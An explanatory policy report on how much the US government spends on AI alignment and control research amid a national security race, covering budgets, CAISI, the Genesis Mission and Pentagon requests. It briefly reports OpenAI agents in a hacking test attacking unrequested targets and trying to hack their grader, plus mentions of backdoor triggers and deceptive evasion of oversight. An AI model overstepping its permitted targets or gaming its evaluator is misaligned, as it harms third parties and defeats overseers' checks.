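# Government Spending on AI Safety Research During a Security Race

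## What would it mean for a government to invest in AI safety during a race?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Governments support it by funding universities and companies to do it, by running testing institutes, and by requiring developers to do it at their own expense. Many officials now regard AI as a national security issue, and some commentators want the state to take over the companies that build the most capable systems. People who follow the field disagree about whether such a shift would lead to more safety research or less.

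### Alignment, control and the race

Alignment research, the kind of safety work most in dispute, aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and to check that they do. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, describes alignment more loosely, as behaviour that runs parallel to human values and intent. The difference matters when the developer is a state, because a targeting system that does exactly what a defence ministry intends is aligned in the narrower sense, even if others reject the ministry's values.

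Alignment is only part of AI safety. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists the danger of losing control of AI systems in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), along with the danger of people misusing them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. A ministry that pays for tests of whether a chatbot would help someone build a biological weapon is spending on AI safety, but it may not be adding to alignment research.

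Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down an AI system. Official definitions are similar but not identical. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is broader and covers any risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The widest definition, in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), includes a chatbot getting around one of its own guardrails.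 California's law on frontier AI also uses the term, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition that regulators could act on. A government can count far more of its spending as work on loss of control under the wide definition than under the narrow one.

Experts also disagree about how likely loss of control is. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but worth attention because the harm could be so severe.

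A security race is a competition in which states treat falling behind in AI as a threat to national security. President Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins" (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Some people who want a slower pace accept part of this reasoning. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Leo McKee-Reid, who heads an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that China fears the same catastrophe and that giving up on international policy is premature.

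### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Amodei describes it, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In September he asked all frontier developers, the companies and institutes that train the most capable models, to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia,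 disagreed. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of that month, but by 30 November, when several of them repeated the request more loudly, Congress had passed no new law. By then, developers were asking the government to impose limits that they did not trust one another to keep voluntarily.

### Who does the research

Until recently, a government that wanted more alignment research could think in terms of hiring people. AI systems now do part of the work of building AI, so "AI research labour" means the combined work of human researchers and AI systems that do research. It is usually measured in researcher-equivalents, each being the amount of work one human researcher would do.

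The most detailed public evidence on how much AI contributes to AI development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes the main findings. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, though human researchers remained in charge. Staff who used the strongest internal model thought they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. This figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and the gap between it and the 1.9 estimate is a reason not to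 treat such self-reports as measures of output.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The interpretation is in dispute too. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

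Labour here can be human or artificial, and research compute is the computing power used to run experiments. Each limits how useful the other is, because ideas are worth little until they are tested. When a company's researchers start producing more ideas, it will therefore buy more compute to test them, and Tadepalli argues that part of the speed-up should be attributed to that compute. By his estimate, AI's share of the speed-up falls from METR's 80% to less than half. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the same report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires roughly a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

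Even on the lower estimate, AI does a substantial part of the work. The company or state directing an AI project now decides how to divide both its human and machine researchers between making systems more capable and making them safe. The safety share is the fraction of a project's AI research labour that goes to alignment research. Developers' statements about this share can be vague. Amodei, for example, says that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI's risks.

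### From oversight to ownership

States can influence that division without owning anything. In *Soft Nationalization*, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke (2024) use the title term for the wide range of options between ordinary regulation and total nationalisation, in which a government takes full ownership and control of a private industry or organisation. Under soft nationalisation, a government steers private developers through contracts, security rules and legal powers without taking full ownership.

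The essay sorts the available powers into thirteen sets, most of which run from mild to drastic. For oversight, the government might first demand data on a developer's operations, then carry out inspections, and finally station officials permanently in the laboratory, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. It might ask for notice of large training runs, then for prior approval, then for a licence, and in an extreme case ban them. Joint work could start with single contracts and end with a federal agency that absorbs the developers' main teams. Ownership could start with a minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25%, followed by a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions, a majority holding such as Washington took in General Motors in 2009, and finally a full buyout, for which the precedent is the railway company Conrail in 1976.

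A state-directed AI project is one whose goals and budget a government sets. Private contractors may do all the work, so these projects can fall at many points along this range.

Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* argues that total nationalisation is unlikely because American policymakers believe private competition produces innovation, several of the AI companies were each worth more than a trillion dollars, and Washington could get most of what it wanted at lower cost by combining milder powers. Akash, commenting on the paper, objected that this treats AI as a normal technology. He argued that a government truly alarmed about superintelligence would find a way round the legal and financial obstacles, and that the result would be full nationalisation or something indistinguishable from it. A reply on the paper's behalf said that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it,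 and that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control.

Later events offer some support to both sides. Trump said in a TIME interview that the government "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, modelled on the 2025 deal in which it bought about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a board seat. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposal for OpenAI to donate shares to a public fund. Buying an Intel-sized stake would cost about $139 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking, which supports Cheng and Katzke's doubts about a buyout. Akash's side can point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* presents this as the kind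 of dispute that makes nationalisation plausible, because a state will not readily let a supplier veto how it uses a tool it cannot do without.

Some people now openly argue for the far end of the range, nationalising AI companies. Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes every form of state ownership. The institute uses "soft" nationalisation to mean equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, a narrower sense than Cheng and Katzke's.

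These powers could raise or lower the safety share, depending on how a government uses them. Cheng and Katzke describe a hypothetical arms race in 2029. Washington learns of Chinese advances in drone swarms and requires developers to put substantial resources into military AI. It also appoints directors to their boards to make sure the work speeds up defence projects. These measures fund no alignment research and could easily draw researchers away from it. But a government could also use contracts and board seats to demand alignment work, and a rule requiring approval for large training runs could hold a project back until that work was done.

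### Share, amount and time

Arguments about whether a race helps or harms safety often run together the safety share, the total amount of alignment work, and the time available for it. Simple arithmetic connects them:

alignment work = AI research labour × safety share × time

The figures below are made up for illustration. Project A could be a private developer, and Project B could be a larger programme that a state has assembled in a hurry.

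| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| AI research labour (researcher-equivalents) | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Safety share | 10% | 6% |
| Time available | 12 months | 9 months |
| Alignment work (researcher-years) | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| All other AI research (researcher-years) | 9,000 | 28,200 |

From A to B, the share falls by 40% and the time by 25%, while the amount of alignment work rises by 80%. Critics and defenders of the state programme could therefore both cite the table accurately.

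Who is right depends on what alignment research is like. If it consists mostly of separate tasks that many researchers can do at once, B is better off. If much of it consists of experiments that depend on the results of earlier ones, 800 extra researcher-years may not make up for three lost months. And if each gain in capability creates new alignment problems, what matters is how much alignment research a project does relative to its other research. That comparison favors Project A, which does nine researcher-years of other work for every one on alignment, while Project B does nearly sixteen.

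Limited compute could also remove most of B's advantage. Suppose that B had no more computing power for alignment experiments than A, and that alignment progress followed Greenblatt's formula. The second assumption is a guess, since he built the formula for AI software in general. At any moment B would have 2.4 times as much alignment labour as A (2,400 researcher-equivalents against 1,000), but would progress only about 1.6 times as fast. After nine months it would have made about 1.2 times the progress that A makes in a year.

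Real decisions change these quantities separately. In November 2026 Anthropic added time by delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and security. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* noted that, by Amodei's account, the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which raises the share.

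In a race, how long a project can delay for safety work depends on its lead over its nearest rival. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of that lead over China, and could use up most of a lead over another American company. In 2024 Cheng and Katzke cited an estimate by the analyst Paul Scharre that Chinese models were eighteen months behind. The two estimates come from different people, so they are weak evidence that the gap has narrowed, but a government that believed it had narrowed would see less room for delay.

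A larger public budget for alignment research increases the amount of work done, provided the money does not merely replace what developers would have spent anyway. Safety's share of spending also depends on how much the same government spends on making AI more capable. The budget figure does not show how many months the researchers will have.

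## How much has the US federal government spent on alignment research since 2023?

The US federal government has spent about $20 million on alignment research since 2023 by a strict count, and about $270 million by a generous one. The federal budget has no line for alignment research, so the total depends on which programmes are included. Federal agencies report spending roughly $3 billion a year on all AI research and development. Presidents Biden and Trump both called for research on AI safety, but neither committed much money to it.

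### What the White House ordered

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies training the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the Commerce Department. Biden also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that sets measurement standards, to write guidelines for testing AI. He told the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The order mentioned loss of control only in a definition, which listed evading human oversight by deception among the dangerous capabilities of a powerful model.

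Only Congress can appropriate money, so a president cannot do it by executive order. Agencies had to pay for the work out of their existing budgets, and Biden set aside no money for alignment research. The most concrete help for researchers was a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power and data. Alignment researchers could apply, but the pilot was also open to other AI researchers.

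Two days after Biden signed the order, his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST. Congress gave it $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. (Fiscal 2024 began in October 2023.) The money had to cover staff, guidelines and tests. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine new models before and after release. Its first published tests, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, dealt mainly with biology, cyberattacks and software development. Testing what a model can do is safety work but not, strictly speaking, alignment research.

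Biden came closer to ordering alignment research in his National Security Memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024, in which he told several departments to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness. The suggested topics included interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. Biden named no budget for this research either, and he left office three months later. Much of the memorandum was about getting AI into use by the military and intelligence agencies and protecting American developers from spies. It also made the institute the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing, and assigned classified tests of cyber and nuclear risks to the National Security Agency and the Energy Department.

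Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, ending its reporting requirements for companies. Alignment researchers lost little funding directly because the order had never provided them any. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus on risks he considered demonstrable, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the use of foreign AI systems. Its annual budget stayed at $10 million.

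The clearest presidential call for alignment research came a month later, in the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, subtitled *Winning the Race*. The plan recommended a technology programme on interpretability, control (keeping an AI system within set limits even if it tries to get round them) and robustness (withstanding inputs designed to make the system fail). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, was to lead the programme with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science. The reasons were as much military as scientific, since nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, and commanders cannot safely rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. The plan also proposed prioritising these subjects in the next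 national plan for AI research and holding a hackathon in which academics would look for flaws in AI systems.

Trump's advisers put alignment research on the agenda because they wanted to win the race, which is evidence against the view that officials who think in terms of a race will drop alignment. But they set no budget or deadline for the programme, and the agencies named in the plan had to find the money themselves.

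### Counting the research programmes

The federal programme that most plainly fits the definition of alignment research is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which opened in 2023 with about $20 million for grants of up to $800,000 each. Part of the money came from the private funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Applicants had to show how their work would make machine-learning systems safer, and eligible topics included transparency and the detection of unusual behaviour. Many projects concerned robots, vehicles and other physical systems rather than frontier language models. NSF separately awarded about $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing service led by Northeastern University that lets researchers look inside large language models while they run.

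Defence and intelligence agencies probably spend more, on work that is harder to classify. Seven programmes active at some point since 2023 have a reasonable claim to be included:

- DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception developed defences against inputs designed to fool machine-learning systems.
- DARPA's Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning combines neural networks with logical rules so that engineers can check the results.
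- DARPA's In the Moment studies whether an algorithm's decisions in situations such as battlefield triage match those of trusted human experts.
- DARPA's AI Quantified looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do and when it will fail.
- DARPA's Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness tests military AI by attacking it.
- TrojAI, at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, developed ways to detect hidden triggers planted in a model.
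- IARPA's BENGAL studies the flaws and vulnerabilities of large language models.

None of these programmes began as a response to loss of control, but they are still hard to leave out. A model that behaves well until it meets a secret trigger, the kind TrojAI studies, presents a tester with much the same problem as a model that conceals its aims until people trust it. In the Moment measures how closely a machine's choices match a person's, which is alignment in the literal sense, but it studies medical decisions under pressure. A researcher worried about superintelligence could learn from either programme but would probably not have designed it.

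The table adds up the items over fiscal years 2024 to 2026 and counts all of each NSF programme's funding in that period. The strict column includes half of the Safe Learning money, on the assumption that half was federal, and excludes testing and defence work. The generous column includes an assumed average of $10 million a year for each defence and intelligence programme. That is a round number of the right order of magnitude for such programmes, not a figure from their budgets.

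| Item | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10 million | $20 million |
| NSF National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million | $9 million |
| AI Safety Institute, later CAISI | none | $30 million |
| Seven DARPA and IARPA programmes | none | $210 million |
| Total | about $20 million | about $270 million |

Federal AI research and development, at $3 billion a year, would come to about $9 billion over the same period. The strict total is about 0.2% of that and the generous total about 3%. If a quarter of the testing and defence work counts as alignment research, which is a guess, the total is about $80 million, or a little under 1%. These shares are probably too high, because the $3 billion leaves out much of what the Pentagon spends on AI, for which it requested about $1.8 billion in fiscal 2024.

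The largest uncertainty is the defence figure. If the seven programmes cost twice as much as assumed, the generous total would rise to about $480 million. The count also leaves out classified research, the salaries of government scientists, and ordinary NSF grants that fund alignment work under programmes whose titles don't show it. It omits the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's effort to apply AI to science. It also excludes NSF's institutes for trustworthy AI, because much of their work concerns fairness and public participation. Including some of these would raise the total, but seems unlikely to change the conclusion that alignment receives a small share of the public money spent on AI.

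### CAISI's budget

For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million through CAISI, according to the explanatory statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*.

Supporters of a larger budget have mostly argued that it would help the US compete. In April 2026, 26 organisations, including AI safety groups such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, asked House appropriators for more money in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The letter listed interpretability, testing and security among the work to support, but opened by saying that the funding was critical to keeping America's edge. It also tied the funding to the administration's Action Plan. The safety groups evidently expected the security race to help them get money from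 a Republican House.

The administration asked for more money for fiscal 2027. Under its request, NIST's AI budget would rise from $56 million to $73 million and CAISI's total would reach $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. In slides for a June meeting, NIST's budget director and policy director put the CAISI figure at $28 million, up from $11 million (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*). The difference seems to come from about $1 million of routine adjustments, which only the slides count toward CAISI. Either figure is about two and a half times CAISI's present budget.

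Most of the increase would go to testing. About $11 million would pay for evaluating the capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats of American and foreign AI systems. Another $5 million would pay for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, partly to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". The increase would also pay for 34 new posts. Gates and Szakal mention cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and the analysis of Chinese models. Some of this testing could reveal a model that ignores its developers' intentions, and CAISI's staff could use the results to study why, but neither account of the request includes an alignment project.

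The rest of the same budget request would hurt alignment research more than the CAISI increase would help it. The House Science Committee briefing shows NSF's discretionary funding falling by $4.8 billion to $4.0 billion, a cut of more than half. NSF paid for the two programmes in the strict count. Nobody knows which grants the cut would end, but university groups working on interpretability would compete for much less money. At NIST, the administration proposed cutting quantum research by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million while increasing AI funding. The race with China therefore seems to have protected AI testing at NIST, but not the agency that funds most academic AI research.

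The administration also wanted $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is more than 1,600 times CAISI's requested budget. The comparison shows how the administration ordered its priorities, though it is loose because the money would pay for infrastructure, not research, and the administration sought it through a separate defence package.

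### A testing centre that has stopped publishing

More money would not help much if CAISI could not spend it well, and the centre has had trouble keeping a leader. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the centre has stopped releasing its regular safety assessments and that members of Congress began asking about the halt in August. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now acting director. Former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could let political appointees soften findings about favoured companies.

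Head Topics is a news aggregator that summarizes other reporting, so the details in its article deserve some caution. The "CAISSI" in its headline stands for another of the centre's names, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which follows Trump's decision in September to have the government call AI "super intelligence". According to the article, the centre receives far less funding than its British counterpart.

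If the account is right, the halt deprives outside researchers of findings they could have built on, even if CAISI's staff continue to test models privately. It also means that the $5 million the administration has requested to publish evaluations of frontier models would go to a centre that had stopped publishing the evaluations it already did. Recruitment is another obstacle. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the House hearing in July that people with the necessary expertise could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted them to come for "tours of duty" and agreed that the centre could use more resources.

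### What Congress has proposed

The Commerce Department created CAISI, so another administration could close it or change its purpose again. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363 to write the centre into law, and the House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all, and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

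An authorisation permits spending but does not supply the money, which Congress must appropriate separately each year. The $20 million is also less than the administration had requested for fiscal 2027. Obernolte called the figure insufficient and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and to lift a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman supported an increase, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million. A month later, in the week that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Obernolte repeated at the hearing that CAISI would need close to $100 million a year.

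Even that sum would mostly fund testing. On the same day, the science committee approved other bills that would come closer to funding research, including one for NSF to support training in building trustworthy AI and another to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. Neither bill would create an alignment programme, though both could help alignment researchers in universities.

On 12 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own 2027 spending bills for Commerce, NSF and other agencies. They would give NSF $8.8 billion, about the same as in 2026, rejecting the cut Trump wanted. NIST would receive $1.1 billion, more than the $854 million the administration proposed but less than the roughly $1.3 billion in the House version.

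For alignment research, maintaining NSF's budget is probably the most important decision in the bill, though the senators did not present it that way. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the bill, groups AI with quantum science and advanced manufacturing as fields in which America should stay ahead. It does not mention CAISI or AI safety. The opening pages of the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* likewise present AI research as a way to make the country more competitive. The lack of any mention in the summary is weak evidence about CAISI's allocation, because an amount as small as $10 million rarely appears in a summary. Appropriators set CAISI's 2026 figure in the detailed directions to NIST.

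In a different bill, which funds the Treasury, senators asked the department for a briefing on whether AI models could threaten the financial system by exploiting unknown software flaws, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). The request concerns banks' defences and would not fund research on the models.

None of these bills is law. The committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) is marked as a draft, and by mid-November the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced when members would debate it. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that a temporary measure funds the government until 11 December. Such measures normally hold agencies near the previous year's level, which for CAISI is about $10 million a year.

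If Congress extends the temporary funding into the new year, the decision will pass to the Democrats, who won both chambers in November and take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members. It also reports that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Rules like these could push companies to do more safety work at their own expense, but appropriators would still need to pay for a larger public research programme.

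### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 also relies on their money. Its full title is the White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities (MeriTalk, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it.

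An auditor who found that a company could not explain its model's behaviour might persuade the board to hire more alignment researchers, but the company could also satisfy the auditor with better paperwork and tighter computer security. The reported commitments do not include minimum spending on alignment or any federal contribution to it. According to Head Topics, the administration has also not explained how it will monitor the companies. CAISI would be an obvious body to monitor them if it had the staff and were publishing again.

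Five days after the signing, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's AI strategy, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, takes part from outside government.

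The group has 120 days to report, which makes its deadline 1 February 2027 if counted from 4 October. According to the Hindustan Times, its subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the harm that too much regulation might do. It will also consider whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts by AI systems to get around their safeguards. Clayton has made incident reporting a central priority. On 17 October he said that companies are responsible for what their products do, citing Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing.

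Better reporting would help alignment researchers, who depend on developers to disclose when a system behaves in unintended ways. But the reported plans for the Force include no research budget, and a task force cannot appropriate one. Its best route to more research may be through Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, who oversees DARPA as the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The Action Plan had already given DARPA the lead on interpretability, control and robustness, so the Force could recommend a budget for that programme without proposing a new one. Congress would then have to decide whether to fund it.

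## Do the large AI projects run by the US government fund alignment research?

The two largest AI projects that the US government runs fund very little alignment research, as far as public documents show. One is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in science, for which the White House announced more than $5 billion in July 2026. The other is the Pentagon's request for $46 billion to build government-owned AI infrastructure. Genesis has a small team that tests the safety of its own models, and the reported figures for the Pentagon's request include nothing for safety research.

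### The Genesis Mission's money

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), describes a race for global dominance in AI and calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. He told the Energy Secretary to combine the department's supercomputers and scientific data into one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents that form and test hypotheses.

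The order's safeguards concern cybersecurity, the vetting of users and the protection of classified information. Every year the Energy Secretary must report to the president on six subjects, including the platform's capabilities, its scientific results and its partnerships with companies. The six subjects do not include how reliably the AI systems behave. The first report was due by 24 November 2026.

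Trump attached no budget to the Genesis Mission order. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that the Energy Department paid for most of the early work out of its regular appropriations. The White House announced commitments of more than $5 billion from over 15 agencies in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Much of this is existing money relabeled as Genesis Mission funding. According to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026), Kratsios told the House science committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that federal research funding as a whole would fall in 2027.

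Skinner (2026), writing for the science policy nonprofit SSTI, lists some of the spending. NSF plans to spend $400 million over four years on 20 automated laboratories that scientists can run remotely, and another $183 million on data. The Pentagon plans to spend over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. With the Energy Department's $293 million call for proposals, these items come to about $2.4 billion, none of it for alignment research. The Pentagon supplies more than 60% of the total.

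The Energy Department chose 278 projects from that call, 168 of them led by universities. Skinner describes these projects as sharing up to $5 billion, but that figure must cover the whole government's commitments. Split among 278 projects, it would average $18 million each, more than the $15 million maximum award listed in the department's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a set of slides for applicants.

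The Department of Energy (2026) announced that companies, nonprofits and philanthropies have promised more than $800 million on top of the federal money. The promises include computing time, credits, access to AI models and scientific advice as well as cash, and the department has not said how much is cash. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that have signed agreements with the department. They could bring their safety expertise to the national laboratories, though the announced purpose is to speed up science.

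Genesis may compete with academic alignment researchers for funding. NSF's $400 million for automated laboratories is twenty times what its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme offered. If NSF's total budget stays flat or falls, the money for those laboratories has to come from other grants.

### What the challenges cover

The Energy Department organises the Genesis Mission around a list of national challenges. The department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, issued in February 2026, lists 26, including cheaper nuclear power, fusion, the electricity grid, new materials and the production of nuclear weapons. An expanded list, the department's *Genesis Mission*, has 33 and adds subjects such as childhood cancer, veterans' health and space missions. No challenge on either list is about AI alignment or control.

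The project closest to alignment research is Software Understanding for National Security, which appears only on the expanded list. It aims to verify what third-party and older software does under all conditions. One of its examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faults killed patients. Experts now analyze such programs largely by hand. Under the project, AI agents would do much of that work, using mathematical tools to check their conclusions.

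This could help with one part of AI control. People increasingly rely on AI systems to write software, and a tool that establishes what a program does would let them check code from an agent they do not trust. It would help less with understanding the agent itself, because a large model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers rather than instructions an engineer could read.

Other challenges treat reliability as a condition of using AI. In the expanded list, the entry on the nuclear stockpile requires human supervision and keeps weapons specialists responsible for the most important judgments. But officials removed some safeguards from other entries. In February, the entry on nuclear emergencies called for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and for human approval that auditors could check. The later entry still mentions auditable AI but drops both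 requirements and adds agents for semi-autonomous drones. Officials also removed continuous red-teaming from the entry on detecting foreign nuclear weapons programmes. The descriptions are short, so teams may still do the testing, but applicants would have less reason to budget for it.

The call for proposals also had four topics that cut across the sciences, including cybersecurity for AI-driven research and AI for Scientific Reasoning, which is closer to capabilities work than to safety.

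### A team of eight

The part of Genesis most like alignment research is in its models consortium, ModCon, which builds tools for the scientific teams. The Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026), a presentation from April, names eight people from three national laboratories on its safety and security team. They are building a set of AI agents to examine other teams' models:

1. A "fingerprinting" agent reads a model's code, training method, structure and sample outputs, and compiles a file on it.
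2. Another agent estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are.
3. Red and blue teaming agents look for weaknesses, then exploit them or defend against them.
4. An explainability agent helps the scientists understand how the model arrives at its answers.

The scientists receive a report with suggested changes. They can run the checks on a laptop or have them run automatically whenever they alter the model. There seems to be demand for this. In a ModCon survey that covered only a small subset of the scientific teams, five named adversarial evaluation as a top need, the same number that named help with writing code.

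Whether this counts as alignment research depends on the model. A model that predicts how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor can be wrong, but it has no aims that could differ from its designers', so testing it is ordinary quality control. Testing the agents that plan experiments and operate equipment is closer to alignment research, because an agent can pursue a goal in a way nobody intended. ModCon is also building a framework to coordinate thousands of such agents, and the safety team's methods would matter most there.

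The department has not published the team's budget. If all eight people worked on it full time at $500,000 each, a guess that includes overheads, the team would cost $4 million a year. That is $12 million over three years, or about 0.2% of the $5 billion. The true figure could well be lower, as at least one of the eight also has other duties in ModCon. The strict count of federal alignment spending since fiscal 2024 is so small that $4 million a year would be more than half its annual average.

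### The Pentagon's $46 billion

The Pentagon's request is far larger and much less detailed. It is part of a $350 billion defence package that the administration wants Congress to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. MeriTalk reports that $102.5 billion of the package is for new technologies and autonomous systems, including $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

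Infrastructure on this scale would presumably mean data centres, chips, power supplies and secure networks. Industry estimates put the cost at about $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, including chips, so the money could buy roughly one gigawatt of computing capacity. The Pentagon could keep classified data off commercial systems if it owned the machines. It could use them to run AI for intelligence analysis, planning and drones, or to train its own models, but the reported figures do not show how the money is split among these uses.

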